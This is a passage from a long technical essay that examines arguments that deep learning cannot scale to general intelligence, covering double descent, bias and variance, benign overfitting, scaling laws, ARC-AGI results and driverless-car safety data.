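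Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in modern convolutional networks and in transformers, the type of network behind large language models. They defined the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. Test error tended to peak when this number was close to the size of the training set. Longer training also raises the effective complexity, so the test error of a single large network could fall, rise and fall again during training.

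More data could even make a model worse, because additional examples move the threshold towards larger models, and a model that was safely past it may end up on the peak. For some model sizes, a transformer trained on 18,000 pairs of German and English sentences predicted translations worse than one trained on 4,000.

The peak was highest when the experimenters deliberately mislabelled some of the training images. With correct labels, the error on CIFAR-10 only levelled off near the threshold, though a peak did appear on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that at the threshold essentially one function fits the data, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels distorts it everywhere. A larger network can fit the data in many ways, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels and still predicts well elsewhere.

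### Measuring the variance

Test error can fall even when variance rises, if bias falls by more. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) measured the two separately in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*. For each width (the number of units in the hidden layer), they trained 50 networks on different resamples of the training set and compared their predictions. Bias and variance both fell as the networks got wider, even with only 100 handwritten digits to learn from. They also pointed out that the network experiments of Geman and colleagues had not shown the steady rise in variance that Geman and colleagues claimed in their 1992 paper.

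Two networks can differ because they saw different examples or because they started from different random parameters. Neal and colleagues separated these effects and found that the variance due to the starting parameters shrank with width once the networks were large. The variance due to the examples rose slowly with width and then levelled off.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, took similar measurements on ResNet34, a convolutional network with 34 layers. They split the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 in half, trained a copy of the network on each half, and repeated this for three random splits. They varied the network's width from one-eighth of the standard width to four times the standard. As width increased, bias fell steadily, while variance rose to a peak and then fell. Bias was larger than variance,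 so the total error fell throughout.

This result also explains why double descent appears in some experiments and not in others. When Yang and colleagues replaced 10 or 20 percent of the labels with random ones, the peak in variance grew large enough to make the total error rise and then fall too. With clean labels, the fall in bias outweighed the rise in variance. Networks with more layers had less bias but slightly more variance, so the finding applies to wider networks and may not hold for every way of making a network larger.

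Premise 2 is that variance dominates in wide domains. In these experiments bias dominated, even when Yang and colleagues tested the networks on photographs degraded by blur, noise or simulated weather. These results refute the general rule that more parameters mean more variance. But ten categories of small photographs are not a wide domain, so the results don't settle what happens when tasks vary much more.

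### A hundred examples and a thousand features

The error of linear regression can be calculated exactly, so we can use it to see how variance can fall as a model grows. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives the formula. Suppose there are n training examples, each with p features. The features are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 (isotropic features), and the output is a weighted sum of them plus noise with variance 1. We choose the weights that fit the examples best. If several sets of weights fit exactly, we take the set whose squares have the smallest sum.

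The expected error that the noise causes in a new prediction is then

p/(n − p − 1) if p ≤ n − 2, and n/(p − n − 1) if p ≥ n + 2,

and it is infinite between these values. If p is larger than n, the fit also misses part of the signal. With S for the variance in the output that the features explain, this adds an error of S(1 − n/p). The table gives the results for 100 examples, with S = 4 in the last column.

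| Features | Error from noise | Share of signal missed | Total error above the noise, if S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 50% | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% | 3.71 |

The error rises sharply near 100 features because some combination of the features then hardly varies among the examples. Estimating that combination's weight in effect means dividing noise by a very small number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this in terms of eigenvalues, which measure how much the examples vary in each direction. The smallest eigenvalues approach zero at the threshold, and the variance depends on their inverses.

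A model trained on a single example shows why the variance then falls. Suppose the example's output is pure noise with the value 1. If there is one feature, with the value 0.1, an exact fit needs a weight of 10, and the model predicts 10 for a new case in which the feature equals 1. Now suppose there are 100 features, each either 1 or −1. The smallest weights that fit the example are all 0.01 in size. In a new case with different random signs, the contributions mostly cancel, and the prediction is typically about 0.1 in size. The model has fitted the noise exactly, but the noise hardly affects its other predictions.

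But a real signal gets spread out in the same way. The model with 1,000 features has very little variance, yet its total error of 3.71 is hardly better than the 4 we would get by ignoring the features. The model with 50 features does much better than either. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) proved in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that, for large samples, the best results always come from having fewer features than examples when the features are isotropic and the model includes all the relevant ones.

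The formula holds the training inputs fixed when it separates missed signal from noise. Geman and colleagues define variance with inputs that vary from one training set to the next, so under their definition some of the missed signal counts as variance. With 200 features, the missed half of the signal splits equally into squared bias and variance. With 1,000 features, squared bias is 81 percent of the signal and the additional variance is 9 percent. The totals in the table are the same under both definitions.

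### When an exact fit does little harm

Low variance is therefore not enough to explain why large networks succeed. The training method must also prefer functions that resemble the true one.

In linear regression, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero always remain such a combination. Only one such combination fits the examples exactly, and it has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the exact fits. Ordinary training would therefore have produced the preference for small weights in the table's example without anyone imposing it.

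For neural networks, the evidence is less complete. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review written for physicists, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) hypothesize that gradient descent tends towards the simpler of the functions that fit. In the lazy regime, a limit they describe, a very wide network's parameters barely move during training, and the results for linear regression carry over almost unchanged. Real networks often work far from that limit and learn new features as they train. This can greatly reduce the number of examples they need, but much of what theorists can prove no longer applies to them.

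A preference for small weights helps only if the true function can be written with small weights. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2020) works out when this preference makes an exact fit to noisy data almost harmless. Roughly, the inputs must vary strongly in far fewer directions than there are examples, and weakly in far more directions than there are examples. The total variation in the weak directions must not be too large, and the signal must not lie in them.

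The earlier example meets these conditions if we make the signal depend on only five features with variance 1 and add 10,000 irrelevant features, each with variance 0.001. There are still 100 examples, with a noise variance of 1 and a signal of 4. The model now has 10,005 weights and fits every example exactly. Small weights on the strong features can explain most of the signal, so the fit uses those features first. The noise matches no strong feature, so the fit spreads it over thousands of weak ones, which barely affect new predictions. The error above the noise is roughly 0.09, compared with 3.71 for the model with 1,000 equal features.

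Lavie and colleagues illustrate the same mechanism with polynomials. With the usual scaling of the terms, gradient descent fits as much as it can with low powers and uses high powers only for the remainder. When they varied the number of terms and the strength of the preference for low powers, small models needed a carefully chosen number of terms, while almost any sufficiently large model worked. They also stress that overfitting is not always benign. It can be tempered, noticeably worsening the predictions, or catastrophic, as at the peak of double descent.

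### Structure in the data

These results shift the focus from the number of parameters to the data. An exact fit is harmless only when the important variation in the data lies in a few directions, so it matters whether real tasks have this property.

Images seem to have a low effective dimension. The effective dimension that Spigler and colleagues found for MNIST was only about 15, because many pixels carry information about the same few properties. Hastie and colleagues analysed a linear model of such data, in which every feature is a noisy reading of a small number of hidden quantities. For natural choices of the model's settings, its error kept falling as they added features beyond the threshold, because each one helped to estimate the hidden quantities. Adding isotropic features had only diluted the signal.

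Other researchers have looked for the same simplicity in the trained network. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) counts the directions in parameter space that the training data actually determine. The paper calls this number effective dimensionality too, though it describes a fitted model and not the data. Among models that fit their training data almost perfectly, those with a lower count generalised better. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) reports a related result for CIFAR-10. By its measure, bigger networks do not necessarily learn functions that are more complex on unseen images. If so, the classical curve relating complexity to error could still be right, and the only mistake may have been measuring complexity by the number of parameters.

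*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes that double descent is not unique to deep learning, since it also occurs in linear models and in random forests, which average many decision trees. Past the threshold, a larger model can fit the data equally well while being more compressible. Regression therefore does not have one of the limits that critics attributed to it.

Another kind of structure is composition. A page of writing consists of letters and a letter consists of strokes, so a program can recognise the page in steps that each depend on only a few earlier results. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) proved that suitable deep networks can exploit this. If every step is Lipschitz and takes at most two inputs, the error falls about as fast as it would for a function of two variables. Cutting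 the error tenfold then takes about 100 times as much data, even for an image with 256 pixels, compared with 10¹²⁹ times as much when only smoothness is assumed. The proof applies to networks that fit the data nearly as well as possible under certain restrictions on their connections, but it does not show that gradient descent will find them.

### Two ways to run short

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, separate two situations in which more data reduces a network's error.

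In the variance-limited regime, the network stays the same size while the training set becomes very large. The network's error approaches the lowest a network of that size can reach with unlimited data, and the remaining gap is proportional to 1/D, where D is the number of examples. This follows from averaging, because random fluctuations in the fitted parameters shrink in proportion to 1/D. The exponent does not depend on the number of dimensions, so the gap may start larger for a wider domain but shrinks at the same rate.

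The resolution-limited regime applies when the network is large enough and the examples are too sparse to show the function in detail. The exponent depends on d, the effective dimension of the data. With D examples, the typical distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks only as D^(−1/d). If the true function is smooth and the network fills the gaps with nearly flat pieces, its error is proportional to the square of that distance, so its squared error falls as D^(−4/d). Cutting the squared error tenfold then takes 10^(d/4) times the data, which is about 5,600 times for d = 15 and about 560 million times for d = 35. The same argument applies to network size when data are plentiful, since a network with few parameters can represent only limited detail.

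Premise 2 combines the word "variance" from the first of these two regimes, where more accuracy requires only modestly more data, with the explosive demand for data from the second. A critic can still argue that wide domains need unobtainable amounts of data, but would have to show that such domains have a high effective dimension and too little further structure to compensate. Counting parameters or input variables does not show this.

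### Where the 1992 dilemma survives

Noisy labels remain a problem, particularly for a model near its threshold. Penalizing large weights or stopping the training early is a good remedy, because either keeps the model from fitting the noise. Hastie and colleagues showed for linear regression that a well-chosen penalty always does better than the exact fit when the features are isotropic, and Belkin, Hsu and Xu note that it also removes the double-descent peak. Such a penalty adds some bias but reduces variance, which is the compromise that Geman and colleagues recommended.

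Widening a network cannot fully make up for a small data set. Extra width reduces the variance due to random starting parameters, but the part due to the examples levels off above zero. The 100 digits in the experiment of Neal and colleagues were enough to show the trend in variance, but they do not include all the ways people write a seven. Knowledge of the task also remains useful when examples are scarce. Belkin, Hsu and Xu calculated an example with 100 relevant variables and only 40 training cases. The best model used all 100 variables if nobody knew which mattered most, but fewer than 40 if someone could rank them by importance.

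Some targets have no structure to learn. Learning a million entries in a telephone directory tells us almost nothing about the next one. A large network could store every entry and would still have to guess the number for a new name, as a small one would. The 1992 argument holds in full for such tasks, but premise 2 would be true only if much of what a general system must know resembled the directory more than handwriting.

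## Wide domains: rare cases and inputs unlike the training data

Premise 3 concerns tasks that fall between the telephone directory and handwriting, which include most of what people want from a general system. If networks cannot extrapolate, they should fail more often as their domain widens. But a domain can widen in several ways, and each causes a different problem.

Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings made in Phoenix. A horse on the motorway is part of Phoenix traffic, but it may appear once in the recordings or not at all. It is a rare case within the training distribution, the probability distribution from which the examples come. If the program has to drive through a snowstorm in Oslo, the distribution has changed, which statisticians call distribution shift. A program can also have trouble with inputs larger than those it trained on, as when one that learned to plan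 delivery rounds with ten stops has to plan one with 500.

More recordings from Phoenix would eventually include the horse but would never include much snow. A model trained on even a vast number of ten-stop rounds might not learn a rule that works for 500 stops.

### Rare cases

Training minimises average error, which a rare case hardly affects. If an event happens once in a million miles and the program always handles it wrongly, fixing this barely changes its average error. But 10,000 different events like this would together cause a mistake every 100 miles. Researchers call such a collection of rare cases the long tail.

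Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how well models handle rare kinds of images. They tested 24 models that generate images from text and ten versions of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. CLIP can sort photographs into categories without being trained on that task. A program uses it to compare each photograph with phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish" and picks the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification, a name that suggests the network recognises things it has never seen.

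The researchers took 4,029 concepts from 27 sets of test tasks and counted how many training examples contained each one in both the image and the caption. Accuracy on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its frequency, so if going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds five percentage points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another five. The pattern held across model designs and training sets. It also held after the researchers took a collection of 200 million training images and removed the 50 million most similar to the test images.

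Marcus took this result as proof that scaling will never lead to general intelligence, because "there will always be outliers". The study does show that these models learn rare concepts inefficiently. But the test concepts were in the training data, so the study isn't evidence about extrapolation, and Udandarao and colleagues themselves say that "zero-shot" is the wrong word. The trend also compares different concepts, so it does not directly show how much a model's accuracy on one concept would improve if developers added more examples of it.

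Developers can add those examples without enlarging the whole data set in proportion. To get ten times as many pictures of a rare bird, they can search for that bird instead of collecting ten times as many images of everything. Udandarao and colleagues found that largely the same concepts are common or rare in different web collections, so deliberate rebalancing is likely to help more than another general crawl. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports that a model shown rare concepts more often during training beat a comparable model on the rare categories of ImageNet after seeing half as many examples, and lost very little accuracy on the common ones. Accuracy was still low on some common categories, so frequency does not fully explain accuracy.

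It matters more whether a model needs examples of every combination of things. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for test photographs whose objects all occurred in the training data, but never all together. When CLIP had to find the right image for a caption, 17 to 44 percent of the test cases were such new combinations, depending on the training set, and it did about as well on them as on familiar ones. When it had to find the right caption for an image, it did slightly worse on new combinations.

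Accuracy on a new combination depended on how often each object had occurred separately. The researchers predicted it from the geometric mean of the frequencies, so an object with 10,000 examples and one with 100 count the same as two objects with 1,000 each. A rare object therefore lowers the predicted accuracy of any combination that includes it. But the study's 945 nouns form about 446,000 pairs, and the model apparently needed enough examples of the nouns, not of the pairs, which would greatly reduce the data required.

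This is the compositional structure that makes a wide domain learnable. The test was easy, though, because a model can often find a picture of a dog and a bicycle by detecting each separately. Wiedemer and colleagues warn that performance may be harder to predict when the model must also match properties to objects.

### Larger problems of the same kind

Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, calculate how many examples of one size a learner must train on to predict accurately at that size and every larger one. The problems they study concern sets and graphs. A graph is a collection of points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule.

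They assume that the true rule is a weighted sum of pattern frequencies, such as how often triangles occur in a graph, and that the weights are the same whether the graph has 10 points or 10,000. The learner only has to estimate the weights, and once it has them, moving to a larger graph adds no error.

There are too many patterns for a learner to cover. Patterns are more complex when they involve more interactions between elements. If objects can be of any size, the number of distinct patterns grows almost exponentially with complexity for sets, and faster than exponentially for graphs. But n examples are enough to estimate only about n weights, so the learner can cover patterns only up to a complexity that grows roughly as a power of the logarithm of n.

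How much this matters depends on how quickly the complicated patterns lose importance. Suppose that the total contribution of patterns above complexity k shrinks only as 1/k, that each element of a set has one feature, and that we can ignore constants. For sets of exactly three elements, the data needed grows polynomially as the error shrinks, and each halving of the error takes 16 times as much data. For sets of every size at once, the error with n examples is about 1/(ln n)², so the data needed grows exponentially. An error of 0.01 takes 22,000 examples, 0.005 takes 1.4 million and 0.0025 takes 485 million, so each halving multiplies the data by a larger factor than the last.

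If the contribution of complicated patterns shrinks exponentially at a fast enough rate, halving the error takes only about twice the data. Tahmasebi and Weber mention rules that depend only on local parts of a graph as a natural example. They also stress that their result concerns the hardest rules in a broad class and does not mean that every task is hard.

This result makes one of the critics' worries precise, but it isn't specific to deep learning. The lower bound applies to every method of learning from the same examples, so a brain that started with no further knowledge of the rule would face it too. The comparison with a fixed size also needs care, because a polynomial data requirement can still be enormous. Under the same formula, halving the error on sets of exactly 100 elements eventually takes 2¹⁰¹ times as much data.

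Addition suggests why networks can handle some tasks on inputs longer than those in their training data. The theorem does not cover addition, because the order of digits matters, but the carrying procedure is the same in every column. A network that has learned this procedure, rather than shortcuts that work only for short numbers, can add long numbers if given enough steps.

### Average accuracy and exact rules

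György, Lattimore and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) that such shortcuts result naturally from how developers train models. Statistical learning aims for a low average error on inputs like the training examples. Exact learning, which the computer scientist Dana Angluin formalised in the 1980s, requires the right answer for every possible input. The researchers contend that general intelligence needs exact learning because a single wrong step can ruin a deduction.

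Their clearest example compares two binary numbers. One rule outputs yes if the first number is greater than or equal to the second, and the other outputs yes only if it is greater. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal. Two random 50-bit numbers are equal about once in 10¹⁵ cases, so a learner that receives random examples needs about 10¹⁵ of them to tell the rules apart reliably. If it picks the wrong rule, its average error is only about 10⁻¹⁵, which counts as success by the statistical standard.

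Again, this holds for any learner, but only if the examples are random. A teacher who knew the candidate rules could show the learner which one was correct with one pair of equal numbers. György and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple classifier that draws the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. It can learn any rule of this linear type from 202 well-chosen examples when the input has 100 binary digits. But the right examples depend on the learner as well as the rule, and a neural network would probably fail with so few.

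György and colleagues also ran an experiment with logic puzzles, which give some facts and rules, such as "if frail then grumpy", and ask whether a statement follows. Earlier researchers had generated puzzles in two ways and trained a network on one kind. It answered new puzzles of that kind almost perfectly but did not generalise to the other, although both followed the same logic. When György and colleagues trained a network to write out each step of the deduction, it solved essentially all the puzzles of the kind it was trained on and 99.9 percent of the other kind.

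The first network supports premise 3, but the second shows that a network fitted to examples can avoid this failure. Both learned by predicting outputs from inputs, but the second learned small steps that both kinds of puzzle share, while the first had to go straight from the question to the answer.

György and colleagues consider 99.9 percent accuracy too low because they want no mistakes at all. That seems a good standard for software that checks proofs or controls dangerous machinery, and small error rates also matter more in long tasks, where errors can compound. But it is a doubtful definition of general intelligence, because people also make mistakes in arithmetic and logic, which they handle by checking their work or using a calculator. György and colleagues concede that present methods may gradually remove the embarrassing mistakes without a change of paradigm, and their proposed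 remedies mostly change what networks learn from or combine them with other programs. Their argument therefore supports changing how networks are trained more than giving up on learning.

### Can samples capture an open world?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe, an entrepreneur trained in medicine and biochemistry, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the much stronger claim that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They say that building it would require software that emulates the human brain and nervous system, and that such software needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. But the brain, they argue, is a complex system, and nobody can build adequate predictive models of complex systems. They think machines will never reach even the general cognitive level of a crow.

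They use "complex system" to mean one whose elements and boundaries change, whose parts affect one another in different ways, and in which small differences can have large effects later. Such a system is also non-ergodic, meaning the average over one long history can differ from the average over many parallel histories.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) illustrates this with a gamble. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability, so her expected wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But a win and a loss together cut her wealth by 10 percent, so a typical player, who wins about half the time, has only about half a percent of her initial stake left after 100 rounds. The expected wealth is then about 130 times the stake because a few extremely lucky players raise the average.

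They then apply the idea to machine learning. A model with a low training error is statistically guaranteed to do well on new inputs only if those inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. They argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future always differs from the sample and a model's success on past data guarantees nothing about its later performance.

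This last step is right, but it doesn't prove their conclusion, because the absence of a guarantee does not mean that the model will fail. Non-ergodicity alone does not make a process unlearnable either. A learner could estimate the two factors in the gamble and their probabilities from a few hundred rounds, then calculate how both the average and the typical player will fare. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this simple example does not represent real complex systems. If so, the main obstacle must be that the rules of those systems keep changing. This is distribution shift, and the harm it does varies from task to task.

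William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also teaches, finds two meanings in the claim that mathematics "cannot" model complex systems. It may mean that no currently known mathematics can, or that no mathematics ever could (*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, 2024). Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but, in his view, support only the first. Their book contains no proof comparable to Alan Turing's, which showed that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, because such a program would lead to a contradiction. The book relies partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for its claim that no mathematical revolution will help.

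Rapaport also asks why a general intelligence would need a perfect model of anything. People act on partial and often mistaken models of the world, and a machine would only have to do about as well. But he thinks language models only appear to understand, and that general intelligence will require combining them with other methods, including programs that reason with explicit symbols.

Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, makes the same point, using hurricanes as an example. If coping with a hurricane requires an accurate long-term prediction, then people don't cope with hurricanes, because they can't make such predictions. If rough forecasts are enough, computers already produce them. He adds that we can build models that behave like hurricanes in general, even though nobody can predict exactly where and when a particular hurricane will reach land. Similarly, a machine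 could have human-level intelligence without copying any particular person.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that people respond well to new situations "without any preparation", and that this ability is what intelligence means. But they are materialists, so they accept that a physical system has this ability. They also make a testable prediction that machines will not cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since nearly every long passage a language model reads is new. A weaker version, limited to passages that are new in some deeper way, could be true, but they do not define how deep the novelty must go.

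Researchers have also tried to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data would take an infeasible amount of computation, but their proof has a similar problem. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) objects that the proof allows situations and human responses to follow almost any distribution, whereas real ones are highly structured.

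### Turning extrapolation into interpolation

Developers usually deal with a new distribution by adding examples from it to the training data. A driving program that also trains on winter recordings from Oslo no longer has to extrapolate to snow. This works best when the correct response to each situation stays the same and only the situations vary more. If Oslo changes its traffic rules, the old recordings become misleading, and the program needs new recordings or some way of being told the new rules.

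Training on more tasks can also reduce the variance of the estimate for each one. Suppose we want to estimate two averages from ten measurements each, and every measurement has a noise variance of 1. Estimating them separately gives each estimate a variance of 0.1. Pooling all 20 measurements into a single estimate for both lowers the variance to 0.05, but adds a bias equal to half the difference between the true averages. If they differ by 0.2, the squared bias is 0.01 and the total error is 0.06, which is better than 0.1. If they differ by 1, the squared bias is 0.25 and the total error is 0.30, three times the error of separate estimates.

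Neural networks have more options than this, since they can share some features between tasks and keep others separate. Even so, real experiments show both outcomes. In 2023, Google DeepMind and a large group of university laboratories pooled recordings from 22 types of robot in a project called Open X-Embodiment. When a laboratory had little data of its own for a task, a network trained on the pooled recordings succeeded about 50 percent more often, on average, than the laboratory's own method. When a robot had plenty of data, the same network did no better than one trained only on that robot's data. A much larger network did benefit from the pooled recordings in that case, which suggests that the smaller one lacked the capacity to learn all the tasks.

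So widening a domain can help when its tasks share structure and the network is large enough, although premises 2 and 3 suggest that it makes each task harder. But developers can add only the situations they think of or find in their data. Problems designed to be unlike anything a model trained on are therefore a fairer test of premise 3.

### Puzzles made to be new

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests aim to do this. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official evaluations use puzzles that are not public, which matters because published tests tend to leak into training data. Landgrebe and Smith cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. The audit found that leading models could reproduce some of the test's solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such leaks weaken the evidence for general intelligence but are not evidence that it is impossible.

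There are now three versions of ARC-AGI. The first two use coloured grids, and the second requires combinations of rules that are harder to find by trial and error. The third consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, says people can solve all of these games.

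| Test | Released | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 10% (GPT-4.5, 2025) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | about 3% (o3, 2025) | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, spring 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also cheaper on the first test, at 52 cents a puzzle compared with about $200 for o3, which scored lower. This undercuts the suggestion that o3's result depended on prohibitively expensive brute force.

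The latest score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. A harness passes on what happens in the game, returns the model's moves and manages the record of earlier moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the right one for comparing models because it is the same for every developer. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI-designed methods for managing that record. The higher score suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lay in keeping track of a long game, and less in working out its rules. The foundation says it does not regard either result as proof of general intelligence.

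Critics can question how far these results count against premise 3, because Claude Opus 4.6 failed almost completely on games that people find manageable. Once a test is public, developers can train models on similar puzzles, so later scores partly reflect a wider training distribution. Scores at a test's release are therefore better evidence about extrapolation than later scores, and on ARC-AGI-3 the release scores were close to zero.

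But the later scores still come from puzzles the developers had not seen. A model that could only retrieve stored answers would not solve them, however much it had practised on others. The time before substantial progress on each version has also shrunk, from more than five years for the first to about six months for the third, if 62.7 percent counts as substantial. The results are evidence against a permanent barrier for systems built on deep learning, though, as with o3, they may be largely due to reasoning at length and not to pretraining alone.

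### Driverless cars

Driving is a harder test in one respect, because nobody can limit what appears on a public road. Marcus wrote that driverless cars were "still just demos" because the supply of outliers is endless. Landgrebe and Smith held that driverless cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, and that this is unattainable in a complex environment. Rapaport replied that human drivers offer no such proof either, and that the important question is whether serious accidents become rarer overall. Driverless cars may have fewer of the accidents that people cause, but they may also introduce new kinds.

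Driverless cars have now driven enough miles to compare their safety with that of human drivers. Waymo, a sister company of Google, said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers estimated that its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

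A company's study of its own product deserves some caution, and it is difficult to compare the cars with human drivers on the same roads and in the same conditions. The cars had also driven too few miles to compare death rates, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles per road death. But the cars are past the demonstration stage, and on most of the available measures they drive more safely than people, despite a very long tail of unusual events.

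Waymo's cars succeed partly because the company keeps their domain narrow. It maps an area in detail before offering rides there, uses laser and radar sensors as well as cameras, and has staff who can remotely advise a car in situations it can't handle. The system also includes a lot of engineering besides the trained network, so its success does not show that learning from examples is enough by itself.

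The failures fit the critics' account better. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a rival of Waymo. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permit, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up the robotaxi business. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Later that month a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road while waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do. The cars could handle a single dark traffic light, but so many sent requests for confirmation at once that the staff could not keep up.

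## Scaling laws and the rising cost of lower error

Developers handle rare cases and unfamiliar inputs largely by collecting more data and training larger networks, which costs money. Premise 4 is that each gain costs more than the last, and the main evidence for this is the scaling laws of language models.

### Three power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages. Let L be the loss on new text, in nats per token. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy when the logarithms are natural, as in the earlier example of the word "local".) They found a law for each case in which only one resource is scarce:

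- With plenty of text but a small network, L = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters.
- With a large network but little text, L = (D_c/D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens.
- With limited compute, divided in the best way between parameters and tokens, L = (C_c/C)^0.050, where C is the compute.

The constants N_c, D_c and C_c set the scale, with fitted values of 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters, 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens and about 2.7 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. These values depend on how the software splits text into tokens, so they have no fundamental meaning.

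The exponents matter more. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. This 5 percent reduction is the same at every size, but it takes another 100 million parameters for a network of 100 million and another 100 billion for a network of 100 billion. Kaplan and colleagues said that such power laws mean diminishing returns. They also found the laws very regular. The compute law held as compute varied by a factor of about 100 million, and the shape of the network hardly mattered.

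Kaplan and colleagues added that the trends must eventually level off, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their own laws contradicted each other at very large scales, where the compute law predicted a lower loss than the available text would allow. The two predictions met at a loss of about 1.7 nats, with roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though they warned that these numbers were highly uncertain. They conjectured that 1.7 might be close to the true unpredictability of text. If so, the gap between the loss and 1.7 would be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself, and even a small decrease in the gap might improve quality significantly.

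### A law with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built such a floor into the formula. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of a perfect predictor. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a network with N parameters, which cannot represent the true distribution exactly, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. These two terms add up to the reducible loss. The formula resembles the earlier split of squared error into noise, bias and variance, although the data term also includes the loss from stopping training while the network is still improving. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

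Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must trade parameters against tokens. For a tenfold larger budget, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps and normally shrinks during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all runs, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes the earlier advice to extrapolating from the early stages of training.

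To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.94 and Gopher's is about 1.99, a difference of less than 3 percent. But Chinchilla's reducible loss is nearly a fifth lower, at 0.25 compared with 0.30. Chinchilla was clearly the better model, scoring more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

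This work produced a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the rule minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train smaller models on far more text than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.

The fit contained an error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points and refitted the same formula, which gave a floor of 1.82 and exponents of about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for tokens. B rose from 411 to 2,085, but the increase in β largely offset this. For 100 billion tokens, the floor and the data term add up to about 2.0 nats in both fits. The new exponents also agree better with the advice to increase parameters and tokens equally.

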